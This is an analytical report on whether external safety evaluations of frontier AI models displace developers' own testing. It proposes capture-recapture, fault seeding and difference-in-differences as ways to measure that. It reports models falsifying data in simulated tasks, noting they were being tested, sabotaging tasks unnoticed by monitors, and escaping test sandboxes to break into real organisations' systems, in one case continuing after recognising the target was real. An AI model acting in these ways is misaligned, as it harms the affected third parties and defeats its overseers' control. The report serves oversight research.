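Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage, and on two of those days it had fast access to a version that showed its reasoning. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not regard such low rates as strong evidence that Astra was safe, partly because the testing period was so short. Astra often mentioned that it was being tested, and did so in about half of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo's result is closer to that of the weak outside tester in the calculation than to that of the strong one.

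AISI also tested whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research and found no instances. Its earlier tests of four other models also confirmed none. These results are reassuring, but after a run of them a developer might be tempted to drop its own tests for sabotage, much as people came to rely on a nearly perfect partner in Cymek and Manzey's experiment.

The system card gives no sign that OpenAI had dropped this work for Astra. In its own tests, OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes sabotage tasks, when told to try, without its monitors raising the highest alarm, and that its written reasoning gave monitors less evidence of misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. AISI's results raised a related concern, suggesting that Astra could complete tasks perhaps ten times as long as before without writing out its reasoning.

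In other cases, outside testers confirmed a developer's favorable results. OpenAI's tests found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at resisting malicious instructions hidden in websites and documents. The security firm Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks of this kind and also found Astra more resistant. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks' estimated success rate was 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra. These results supported OpenAI's claim, but also showed that a persistent attacker could still succeed.

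OpenAI also warned about Astra's hacking ability before outsiders did. In August 2026 the company said the model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level, and it described testing by government agencies and safety organisations as still to come. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company had by then gathered more evidence and run more evaluations. Some of that evidence may have come from outsiders.

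AISI's Zero Energy results in December confirmed a danger that OpenAI had already identified. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The results also let officials judge how expensive such an attack might be. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security.

OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. AISI measured what the model could do with its safeguards disabled, so its result does not show that OpenAI had missed a flaw in them.

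### In what sense are outside tests a complement?

AISI argues that independent evaluations complement developers' internal ones because they provide "a fuller capability profile" than developers may find on their own. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that outsiders should examine whole organisations, because a company can be unsafe even when each model passes its tests. The cases support both points. AISI's test of Astra covered a situation that OpenAI's tests had not, and Rein found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring that testing a model alone would not have revealed.

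Economists call two activities complements only if doing more of one makes the other more worthwhile. If outside and internal testing were complements in this sense, more outside testing would lead developers to do more of their own (crowding in), and the cases provide almost no evidence of that. Outsiders can add findings that the developer lacked even while the developer cuts back its own testing, and everyone involved could still honestly call the two efforts complementary in the looser, everyday sense.

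Timing also limits what outsiders have added. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in December 2025 that the government worked with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before systems were widely used. AISI tested Astra early enough to do that, but CAISI attacked a product that was already on the market. METR and Redwood arrived at OpenAI after the damage had been done, and Rein examined a monitoring system that Anthropic was already relying on.

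The published cases may also give too favourable a picture. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers can substantially influence what is published from assessments that use non-public information. OpenAI chose the examples in its 2025 announcement, which presented the collaborations as a success. A company has less reason to publicise a serious flaw that took months to fix, or an outside test that occupied its staff for weeks and found nothing.

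## Is there evidence that AI developers leave checks to outsiders?

A developer that had come to rely on outside testers might say so in its policies, list fewer tests of its own in its system cards, give its own testers less time, or stop checking work it had handed to a partner. Some of these signs have appeared since 2025, but they could also appear because a developer was racing a competitor, had automated its tests, lacked specialists or wanted to keep its methods secret.

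### What companies say about relying on outsiders

Charnock and colleagues claim in their January 2026 paper on evaluators' access that companies "increasingly rely" on outside results to judge whether a model is safe to release. They say this in the abstract and summary without citing evidence. In the introduction they claim only that companies increasingly use outside results to demonstrate to governments and others that their models are safe enough, and they cite two sources for this. A company can use outside results this way after judging a model's safety from its own tests.

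Neither of the two sources is a study of how companies' own testing has changed. One of them, the Frontier Model Forum's report on outside assessments, comes closest to describing substitution where it says that outsiders can add capacity "during periods of intensive testing". A company that brings in outside testers for a busy month may be avoiding the cost of hiring its own, or it may be running more tests than its staff could manage alone.

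The other source is METR's comparison of safety frameworks. The latest edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), covers twelve companies, all of which say they intend to use internal or external oversight to make sure they follow their frameworks. According to METR's summary of the first three frameworks, those companies meant to explore oversight by third parties or boards, which might also help with evaluations. They were mainly promising to let someone check their conduct, and only secondarily offering to share the testing.

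In some passages that METR quotes, companies describe testing for dangerous abilities as their own job. OpenAI refers to "our capability elicitation efforts", meaning its attempts to bring out everything a model can do. Magic, a smaller developer, commits to developing its own tests with input from experts. Amazon promises safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold, but in the quoted passage it does not say who will run the evaluations.

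*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score was 18%. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and Stelling and colleagues describe independent oversight as largely absent from the frameworks. If companies had cut their internal checks because they had arranged outside ones, the frameworks should instead describe strong outside oversight.

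However, many of the promises are loose enough that a company could test less without breaking them, whether because AISI was testing too or because a competitor was about to launch. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, and that some commitments have become weaker without a clear explanation.

The two companies with the most outside testing have also been praised for their own testing. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, praised OpenAI in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) for strong external testing and comparatively broad risk assessment. It praised Anthropic for committing to third-party audits and for solid tests of whether its models can scheme or do AI research on their own. If outside testing strongly displaced internal testing, companies with more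 of one should tend to have less of the other. But these are also two of the richest developers, and they may be able to afford more of both.

In September 2026, the heads of six companies signed a voluntary document at a meeting with President Trump. According to NPR, they pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". By this wording, the outside evaluator is in addition to the company's own monitoring.

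### Which dangers do outsiders test alone?

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra and the outside testers' accounts show who tested the model for which dangers.

| Danger | OpenAI's own tests | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Yes | AISI |
| Attacking targets outside the assignment | Yes | AISI |
| Sabotage and deception | Yes, for sabotage | AISI, Apollo Research |
| Obeying malicious instructions hidden in websites | Yes | Gray Swan |
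| Help with biological weapons | Covered by its safety framework | SecureBio |

The table lists no danger that OpenAI clearly left to outsiders. OpenAI ran its own tests for the first four, and its framework tracks biological and chemical misuse as one of three categories. But the headings are broad, so OpenAI could still have left some checks within them to outsiders. For example, OpenAI and AISI both tested whether Astra would attack forbidden targets, but only AISI's test involved simulated open-source projects, and the results differed sharply. The table also doesn't show how much testing OpenAI did. If OpenAI had run half as many sabotage tests as it would have without AISI, the entry would still be "yes".

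OpenAI and outsiders were already testing for the same things in 2025. When METR evaluated GPT-5 that year, OpenAI assured METR that the findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, according to Charnock and colleagues. OpenAI was therefore claiming to have comparable results of its own, but the assurance did not include the number of tests that produced them.

Anthropic has added to its own hacking tests since February 2025, when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a set of 40 challenges called Cybench, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The system card for Claude Mythos 5, for example, includes two sets of tests that measure whether a model can find previously unknown security flaws. Outside partners also built some of Anthropic's hacking tests and helped to run them.

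Anthropic's list of tests therefore grew while it was using outside testers, which counts against complete crowding out. Partial crowding out is still possible, because Anthropic might have added even more tests if it had had no outside partners. Claude also became much better at hacking in that time, so the company needed harder tests anyway. Running a set of tests that someone else designed may also take far less staff time than designing one.

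Anthropic says it uses partners because they offer "environments and scenarios more diverse than we could build alone". If so, some hacking scenarios must have existed only because an outsider built them. Leaving these to partners counts as crowding out only if Anthropic could have built some of them itself, and the system card would look the same whether or not it could.

Differences between one year's card and the next can also mislead, because developers choose what to publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the chemical and biological tests in three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports available, yet each included useful details that the others lacked. A developer may have run a test that its card doesn't mention. Secrecy is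 sometimes justified, since full records of a biological test could help an attacker.

### Counting what each side publishes

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, of which 211 came entirely from third parties. They looked for tests or figures on seven social effects of AI, from bias to energy use. They scored each report on each topic from 0 (no mention) to 3 (enough detail for a reader to understand the test and its context).

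Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. This gap may not mean that developers leave the work to outsiders, although Reuel and colleagues describe a "stark division of labor". The way they collected the reports probably widens the gap. They searched for third-party papers that tested for these effects and kept only peer-reviewed ones, but they included developers' reports even if these said nothing about social effects. The scores also measure how much detail developers publish, so a company that tested a great deal but published one vague sentence would score 1.

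The count also leaves out most of the dangers that government institutes test for. Reuel and colleagues looked at joint reports involving AISI, METR and Apollo Research but excluded them because the reports covered other subjects, such as biological weapons.

Changes in developers' reporting over time are more useful for judging crowding out. Outsiders can test a model for bias by asking it questions, but they need information from the developer to find out how much energy its training used, what the training cost or how the developer treated the workers who labelled its data. If developers had cut back because outsiders were doing the work, their reporting should have fallen most on topics that outsiders can test without the developer's help, such as bias. The table below combines Reuel and colleagues' quarterly figures into averages for 17 models released in 2022 and 47 released in the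 first nine months of 2025.

| Topic | Can outsiders test it without the developer's data? | Developers' score, 2022 | Developers' score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Largely | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | Largely | 1.12 | 0.81 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | Largely | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Environmental cost | No | 1.71 | 0.23 |
| Financial cost | No | 0.65 | 0.36 |
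| Treatment of data workers and moderators | No | 0.35 | 0.06 |

Scores fell by between a quarter and two-fifths in the first three topics and by 44% to 86% in the last three. (The seventh topic, privacy, scored very low in both periods and rose slightly.) If crowding out were the main cause, scores in the first three topics would have fallen more than in the last three, so something else must explain most of the decline. The percentages are rough, because few of the models date from 2022 and the mix of developers changed. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines between successive models from the same company. Meta, for instance, reported its bias tests in detail for its early models and only vaguely for its most recent one.

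Developers gave other reasons in ten interviews. One said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies leave out environmental figures because they do not want to look bad, and a third said there were no good tests for bias. Smaller organisations lacked the staff to run evaluations.

Sensitive content received the most consistent attention from both developers and outsiders. Interviewees said companies worry that offensive answers will damage their reputation, and one developer said such answers were easier to define and measure than the other effects. Developers and outsiders may both work on a topic that matters to everyone, whatever effect each group has on the other.

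### Less time before launch

In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some outside testers said they now get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit, so they cannot run large tests before launch. In early 2024, Google gave outside groups several weeks with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had only a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

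The trend has exceptions. Charnock and colleagues also noted that some recent evaluators had been given more time and allowed to read a model's written reasoning.

All these reports are about outside testers. A developer's own staff may have months with a model that AISI sees for a week. Finding out whether outside testing had shortened the staff's work would require the company's own schedules for several models.

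It would also be odd for developers to keep outside tests short if they depended on them. A company that wanted SecureBio to do its biological testing would have good reason to give it more than four business days, while a rushed company would cut testing time for its own staff as well as for outsiders. Axios links the shorter tests to the companies' race to release new models and to the rising cost of computing power. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that the tests are short because access is voluntary and evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies. Any of these causes could shorten outside tests even if developers didn't expect outsiders to do their work.

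Still, a developer can put more trust in an outside test than its length justifies. Managers who see "tested by AISI" on a checklist may not ask how many days AISI had to test the model.

Supporting outside testers can also take staff away from internal testing. In its pilot review of four companies, METR thanked staff at each for putting "substantial effort" into a process that had no established template. The process should take less effort once it becomes routine.

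### Test environments open to the internet

In summer 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI discovered that their models had reached the internet and broken into outside organisations' systems during hacking tests with the evaluator Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). All three companies had assumed that the models could not reach the internet during the tests, but nobody had properly checked. They blamed a misconfiguration.

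According to Anthropic, which gave the fullest account, its models were working in or with a test environment that belonged to the evaluator, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), OpenAI said that Irregular was running its tests and that these should have been isolated from the internet. Irregular said it had "unintentionally" given models access, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Irregular should therefore have kept the environment closed.

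It is less clear who should have verified that it was closed. Anthropic did not say that either company had this job. It said that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests, or monitoring the tests live, would have revealed the problem sooner, and that both companies could have read the records more thoroughly.

The earliest incidents took place in April, and neither company noticed for about three months. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, in an incident that began in a different test environment. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, and it told Irregular on 27 July. By the time of its announcement, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations,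 and neither had noticed anything.

This is the best evidence so far that a developer left a check to an outsider. Anthropic found the incidents within two days of starting to look, so the difficulty of finding them explains little of the delay. Each company may have assumed that the other had made sure the environment was closed, as in the experiments on diffused responsibility.

The check was more about whether the test was safe than whether the model was dangerous, but the two overlap. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company's system and continued. Anthropic would want to know this about its model, but it had not read the records that showed it. Under this report's definition, reading those records is part of the developer's own scrutiny.

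There are other explanations. A developer may reasonably trust equipment from a specialist like Irregular, as a hospital trusts the maker of its scanners. The tests also need some realism. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical because real attackers use the internet. An environment with some permitted access is harder to verify than one with none.

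Developers and governments do not always do better with their own test environments. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal OpenAI test, and AISI's August pause followed an incident in one of its own evaluations. However, OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, while Anthropic's used a connection that was already open, which an ordinary check would have caught.

In a later assessment, Anthropic counted four incidents of its own, all in evaluations built by the same partner. It found no others of similar severity. This might mean Anthropic had checked its partner's environments less carefully than its own. But all four incidents resulted from a connection that should have been closed, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four. A fair comparison would also require the number of tests run in each kind of environment.

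Automation makes effort harder to measure, as Anthropic's search shows. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, more than any safety team could read, so Anthropic had Claude review them. If the company later reports that staff spent fewer hours reading records, it may still be looking more closely than before, but it would also be relying on an AI model to find what people had missed.

Secrecy makes it harder to tell how common such failures are. In August, Irregular published what it called key findings but did not give the total number of incidents, according to The Record. Irregular had earlier declined to say whether there were any beyond those the three developers had announced.

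Both companies promised more checks afterwards. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", monitor its test records continuously and examine its suppliers more rigorously, and Irregular promised new procedures. Anthropic therefore increased its scrutiny, but in response to an accident at a competitor rather than an outside tester's finding.

### Do developers use outsiders enough to rely on them?

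One objection to the crowding-out claim in 2024 was that developers hardly used outside evaluators. METR, then called ARC Evals, had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but it did not appear to have had such access in the following year. A developer has little reason to leave a test to outsiders if they rarely test its models. Thin testing by developers at that time must have had other causes, unless they were already cutting back because they expected the new government institutes to take over.

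The objection no longer holds for the largest developers. At least four outside organisations tested GPT-6 Astra. In the first months of 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and part of a separate report on the risks of automated AI research. The four companies in METR's pilot review gave it more direct access to non-public information than earlier evaluators had received, and more control over what it published.

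Much of this growth has been in outside reviews of developers' reports, and such a review can hardly replace the testing that the report describes. Hacking tests by AISI and Irregular could more plausibly replace a developer's own tests, and they have also become common.

The objection still holds for many other developers. Reuel and colleagues found that third parties mostly test American models, followed by Chinese ones, probably because these are the most popular. Outside testing is not the reason if a small company elsewhere publishes a thin report on a model that no outsider has tested or promised to test.

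## What signs would tell crowding out from added scrutiny?

Crowding out means that a developer tests its models less than it would have if no outsider had tested them, and nobody can observe how much it would have tested. A rise in total testing doesn't rule this out, because the outsider's work can hide a cut in the developer's. A rise in the developer's own testing doesn't rule it out either, because models become more capable every year and the developer would probably have increased its testing anyway.

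A researcher therefore needs a stand-in for the missing amount. One candidate is the same developer's testing for dangers that no outsider examines.

### Comparing areas with and without outside tests

Suppose outsiders start testing a developer's models for hacking and biological weapons risks, but not for privacy leaks or manipulation. The made-up figures below show how many internal tests the developer runs for each group of risks per release.

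| Areas | Before outside testing | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders test too | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| Only the developer tests | 10 | 18 | +8 |

The number of tests the developer runs grew by 8 in areas without outside testing, but only by 4, from 10 to 14, in areas with it. If the number would have grown by 8 in those areas too without outside testing, the developer would now run 18 tests there, so outside testing has crowded out 4. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The study of random safety inspections in California used it to compare changes in injuries at inspected and uninspected workplaces.

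The method assumes that, without outside testing, the number of internal tests would have changed by the same amount in both groups of areas. A researcher can partly check this against earlier releases. If the number rose by about the same amount in both groups before outside testing began, the assumption is more believable.

The biggest problem with the comparison is that outsiders choose areas where danger is growing. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessments particularly valuable for models that are approaching or have reached a danger threshold. A developer would expand its own tests fastest for those same dangers anyway, so the comparison hides crowding out and can make it look like crowding in. Suppose a developer would have gone from 10 to 22 hacking tests if left alone, but reached only 14. It has lost 8 tests to crowding out, but the comparison shows a loss of only 4.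 If it had actually reached 20, the comparison would show a gain of 2 when the true effect was a loss of 2.

AISI may also do the opposite and pick an area that developers have neglected, since it says it avoids duplicating other people's work. Slow growth in that area would then have started before AISI arrived, and the comparison would wrongly count it as an effect of AISI.

The comparison can also mislead when the developer moves staff between areas. Suppose it would have run 16 tests in each group of areas, but it expects AISI to cover hacking and moves specialists from there to privacy. It then runs 14 tests in the group that includes hacking and 18 in the group that includes privacy. The comparison shows a fall of 4, although the total is still 32. If supporting outside testers takes staff away from all areas equally, the comparison shows no effect, even though the developer is testing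 less.

If AISI had time to test for only two of four dangers it thought equally urgent, it could remove the selection problem by picking the two at random, as California picked workplaces. But with only a few large developers and perhaps a dozen dangers, luck would still affect the result for years.

Researchers also need to know which areas outsiders tested and when. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed developers on which outside organisations had tested a given model before release and for which dangers. OpenAI named the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and said outsiders had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. Similar answers for every release would show when outside testing of each danger began. They would also need to include how many days the testing lasted, since four days of outside testing should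 displace less of the developer's own testing than four months would.

Counting internal tests measures scrutiny crudely, because some tests reveal far more than others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should reassure us. Suppose a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, and an acceptable model to one in 2,000. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the odds that it is dangerous fall by only 23%. Suppose also that a red-teaming exercise would succeed against a dangerous model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the exercise fails once, that is as reassuring as clean answers to about 4,400 of those prompts. A developer that replaced four 520-prompt tests with one such exercise would run fewer tests and learn more. Counting the flaws a developer finds, as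 well as the tests it runs, would give a better measure.

### Estimating how many flaws both testers missed

Nobody knows how many flaws there were to find. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and they estimate the total with a method called capture-recapture. They might catch 40 fish, mark them and put them back, then later catch 20 and find marks on 16. Since 80% of the second catch is marked, the 40 marked fish are probably about 80% of all the fish, so the lake holds about 50.

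Software engineers use this method when several people inspect a document for defects. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) describes how it helps a team decide whether to stop inspecting. If most of the defects were each found by only one inspector, many more probably remain, whereas repeated discovery of the same defects suggests that few do.

Let *a* be the number of flaws the developer finds in an AI model, *b* the number the outsider finds, and *c* the number both find. The developer finds *c* of the *b* flaws that the outsider finds, so its detection rate is about *c*/*b*. Dividing *a* by that rate gives an estimate of the model's total number of flaws, *ab*/*c*. The table applies this to two invented years.

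| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Developer finds (a) | 40 | 25 |
| Outsider finds (b) | 20 | 20 |
| Both find (c) | 16 | 10 |
| Estimated total (ab/c) | 50 | 50 |
| Developer's detection rate (c/b) | 80% | 50% |
| Outsider's detection rate (c/a) | 40% | 40% |
| Only the outsider finds | 4 | 10 |
| Both miss | 6 | 15 |

In the later year, the outsider could truthfully announce that it had caught 10 flaws the developer missed, up from 4. It would look more useful, though it was no better at finding flaws. The developer had become worse, and the share of flaws both missed had risen from 12% to 30%. Announcements such as OpenAI's about the two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent give only the number of flaws that the outsider alone found, which can rise because the outsider has improved or because the developer has slackened.

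The outsider's steady 40% suggests that flaws did not simply become harder to find. If they had, its rate should have fallen too, unless the outsider had also become more skilled. But the figures do not show why the developer finds fewer flaws. It may be relying on the outsider or rushing to launch. With only 20 outside finds a year, a gap as large as the one between 80% and 50% would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the developer's true rate had stayed the same.

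Capture-recapture needs two testers, so it cannot be used to measure how well the developer tested its models before any outsider was involved. An outsider who hasn't seen the developer's results could make this possible by testing an old model that the developer had finished examining on its own.

The method requires three numbers, according to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017): how many defects only the first inspector found, how many only the second found and how many both found. In the first year above, these are 24, 4 and 16. A developer could publish these three numbers for each danger without describing any of the flaws.

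METR may soon be able to produce figures of this kind. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. METR will look for misbehaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and will have access to the monitoring records. If METR searches before reading those records, it can count the failures it found, those the monitors caught and those that both found.

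### When the estimate is wrong

Capture-recapture requires the two testers to work independently, without knowing what the other has found. AISI asks developers for their internal results, so this condition may not hold. Suppose that in the first year the outsider looks where the developer has already found flaws, and the overlap rises from 16 to 18. The estimated total falls to 44, the developer's detection rate appears to be 90%, and the two seem to have missed only about 2 flaws. If the outsider instead uses the developer's results to avoid repeating its work, the overlap might fall to 8. The estimated total would then be 100 and the developer's rate would appear to be 40%, which could be mistaken for negligence when the two had sensibly divided the work.

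Closer cooperation can therefore hide crowding out. If an outsider starts seeing the developer's results and following them up, the developer's measured detection rate will tend to rise even if its staff are doing less.

If a developer finds 40 flaws and fixes them before AISI receives the model, AISI can't find any of them, so the overlap is zero and the formula can't give an estimate. Both have to test the same version, so the developer has to give AISI a checkpoint saved before the repairs.

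The formula allows for one tester being more skilled than the other, but it assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. If some flaws are hard for both testers to find, the estimate is too low and the model looks safer than it is. Suppose the model in the first year had 20 more flaws, all too obscure for either tester. The counts would still be 40, 20 and 16, giving the same estimate of 50. But the model would have 70 flaws, the developer would have found 57% of them, and both testers would have missed 26 instead of 6.

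Testers with different specialities cause the opposite error. Outsiders bring specialised knowledge and think of new ways to probe a model, as NPR reported. If the developer mostly finds software bugs and the outsider mostly finds jailbreaks, their findings will overlap little even if each is good at its own job. The estimated total will then be too high and the developer's estimated detection rate too low.

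More testers would help to separate these possibilities. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes four versions of the method, which differ in whether they assume that flaws are equally easy to find and that testers are equally able. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* reports that suitable estimates need at least four inspectors. At least four outside organisations tested GPT-6 Astra, but mostly for different dangers, so few of their findings could overlap. Competitors might also serve as testers. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, but those models were already public, and their developers could have fixed some flaws before release.

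Researchers also have to decide when two findings describe the same flaw. This is fairly easy for a specific jailbreak or a gap in a monitoring system. But hacking ability is a matter of degree, so they would do better to compare how accurately the developer and the outside tester measured it.

### Planting known flaws

Planting flaws for a developer's staff to find, which software engineers call fault seeding, measures the developer's detection rate more directly. Whoever plants the flaws knows how many there are, so the method also works in areas that no outsider tests, and a researcher can combine it with the comparison of areas described above.

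Suppose that before outsiders begin testing for hacking and biological weapons, somebody plants 20 flaws in those areas and 20 in other areas, and the developer's staff find 15 in each group. Two years later, with outside testing under way, the staff find 10 of 20 planted flaws in the areas outsiders test and 16 of 20 elsewhere. Their detection rate has fallen by 25 percentage points in the first group and risen by 5 in the second, a relative fall of 30 points. That would be much stronger evidence of crowding out than a count of tests.

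A planted flaw could be a copy of the model trained to reveal one dangerous step when a user asks in a particular way, or it could be a false record. Anthropic took about three months to find real break-ins in its hacking-test records. If somebody had added a few fake ones in April 2026 and staff hadn't reported them, that would soon have suggested that nobody was reading the records.

OpenAI already runs a similar kind of test on its software. In October 2026, according to Business Standard, it described testing its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable the monitors. These tests measure how well the monitors work, but not whether staff look less carefully where they expect AISI to look. OpenAI would also have to repeat the same kind of test over several models to show a trend.

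Planted flaws should resemble real ones, because the developer's detection rate will look too high if they are easier to find. A fall in that rate over time would still be informative as long as the planted flaws stayed equally difficult to find. Staff who know about the exercise may search harder than usual, so the person who plants the flaws should not announce the timing. Unannounced visits at the evaluator's discretion, which Charnock and colleagues list as an option for embedded assessments, would suit this purpose. Nobody should plant a flaw in the version meant for release, because it might reach the public.

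### Recording a verdict before the outsider reports

Before it sees the outsider's findings, a developer could also record which tests it ran, their results, how many staff-days they took and whether it would release the model on that evidence. It could then give a sealed copy of the record to a third party or publish a hash, a short code computed from the document that would no longer match if anyone changed a word.

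Medicine similarly requires researchers to register trials in advance, which makes it harder to choose the question after seeing the results. Kaur recounts how failures such as thalidomide, a drug that regulators had judged safe based on small trials, led to this requirement and to one for larger trials.

For AI, the record would make the overlap count more trustworthy. When an outsider reports a flaw, the developer has a reason to say it already knew, and a dated list would show whether it did. If a company's pages on privacy were full but its pages on hacking contained only a note that AISI's results were due next week, that would be fairly direct evidence that it was relying on AISI. If the company had written "ready to release" and changed its mind after AISI reported, the record would show that the outside test had affected its decision.

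In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that many of METR's conclusions "match my own", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the following weeks. McCandlish may well have reached those conclusions first, but readers could not check. Although METR's report was about the pace of development, the same difficulty arises when a company says that an outsider's safety tests agree with its own.

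Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, so the developer has to state those claims first. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo will assess four claims, including that OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developers. This commits OpenAI to its conclusions in advance. To measure OpenAI's own effort, the company would also have to record what evidence it had for each claim before Apollo started work.

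Keeping such records may change how much a developer tests. In Cymek's experiment, inspectors who went first and knew a partner would see their marks seemed to work harder than people working alone. A company that has to file its results may likewise run tests it would otherwise have left to others. Researchers would then underestimate how much crowding out occurred before the records began.

### Five signs in a developer's records

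Capture-recapture and planted flaws need cooperation that no developer has yet arranged. Records that a company probably already keeps could also provide evidence, though each kind could be explained in more than one way.

| Sign | If outside testing crowds out | If outside testing crowds in |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Grows more slowly, or shrinks, where outsiders test | Grows faster where outsiders test |
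| Tests dropped | The developer drops tests that outsiders also run | The developer keeps them and adds tests for what outsiders found |
| Timing | The developer tests late or waits for the outsider's results | The developer finishes before the outsider starts |
| Repeat failures | Outsiders find the same kind of flaw in the next model | The developer finds it first, or it does not return |
| An outsider withdraws | The developer adds tests of its own | The developer cuts its tests |

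Staff time is the measure closest to the definition of crowding out. But a team that automates its work may examine more in fewer hours, so records should include computing power too. They should also separate a company's own testing from the time its staff spend helping outside testers. If the company counted both as safety work, its total could stay the same while its own testing shrank.

A developer may drop a test for reasons unrelated to outside testing. In response to its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many tests that gave models internet access, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A researcher who compared only the number of tests, without checking why it changed, might mistake this safety measure for reliance on AISI.

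The timing of a developer's own tests was more revealing when outside testers arrived at the end. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that until recently outside testers often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. A developer that left its own hacking tests until then might have been waiting for AISI, but it might also have wanted to test the finished model. Outsiders who work inside a company during training will see models much earlier, so researchers will need to know when each side tested each checkpoint.

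Repeat failures can help show whether a developer learned from an outsider's findings or waited for the outsider to look again. A flaw may also return because it is hard to fix, so it matters most whether the developer or the outsider found it the second time. OpenAI may be the first developer for which this can be checked. In a pilot review between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in its monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. METR has preliminarily agreed to assess the monitors again. It would be a warning sign of crowding out if METR found similar vulnerabilities that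 OpenAI's staff had not looked for.

When an outside tester withdraws for reasons unrelated to the developer, researchers have something close to an experiment. AISI's pause in August 2026 is a candidate because it followed an incident in AISI's own tests. If developers had been relying on AISI, they should have added hacking tests during those weeks. But changes at Anthropic or OpenAI that summer would be hard to attribute to AISI, because Anthropic had stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July over its own incidents and OpenAI was writing new tests after the attack on Hugging Face. The pause is also a weak test because it was short. A developer that has lost its specialists can't replace them in a few weeks and may prefer to wait for AISI to return.

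### Who has the data?

The companies hold most of these records internally. The table shows what was public in late 2026 and what developers would have to add to their usual disclosures.

| Sign | Public in late 2026? | Who holds the data | What developers would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | No | Developer | Staff-days and computing power for each danger and release, with help for outsiders shown separately |
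| Tests dropped | Partly | Developer | A list of tests stopped since the last release, with reasons |
| Timing | Partly | Developer and outsiders | The dates on which each side tested each checkpoint |
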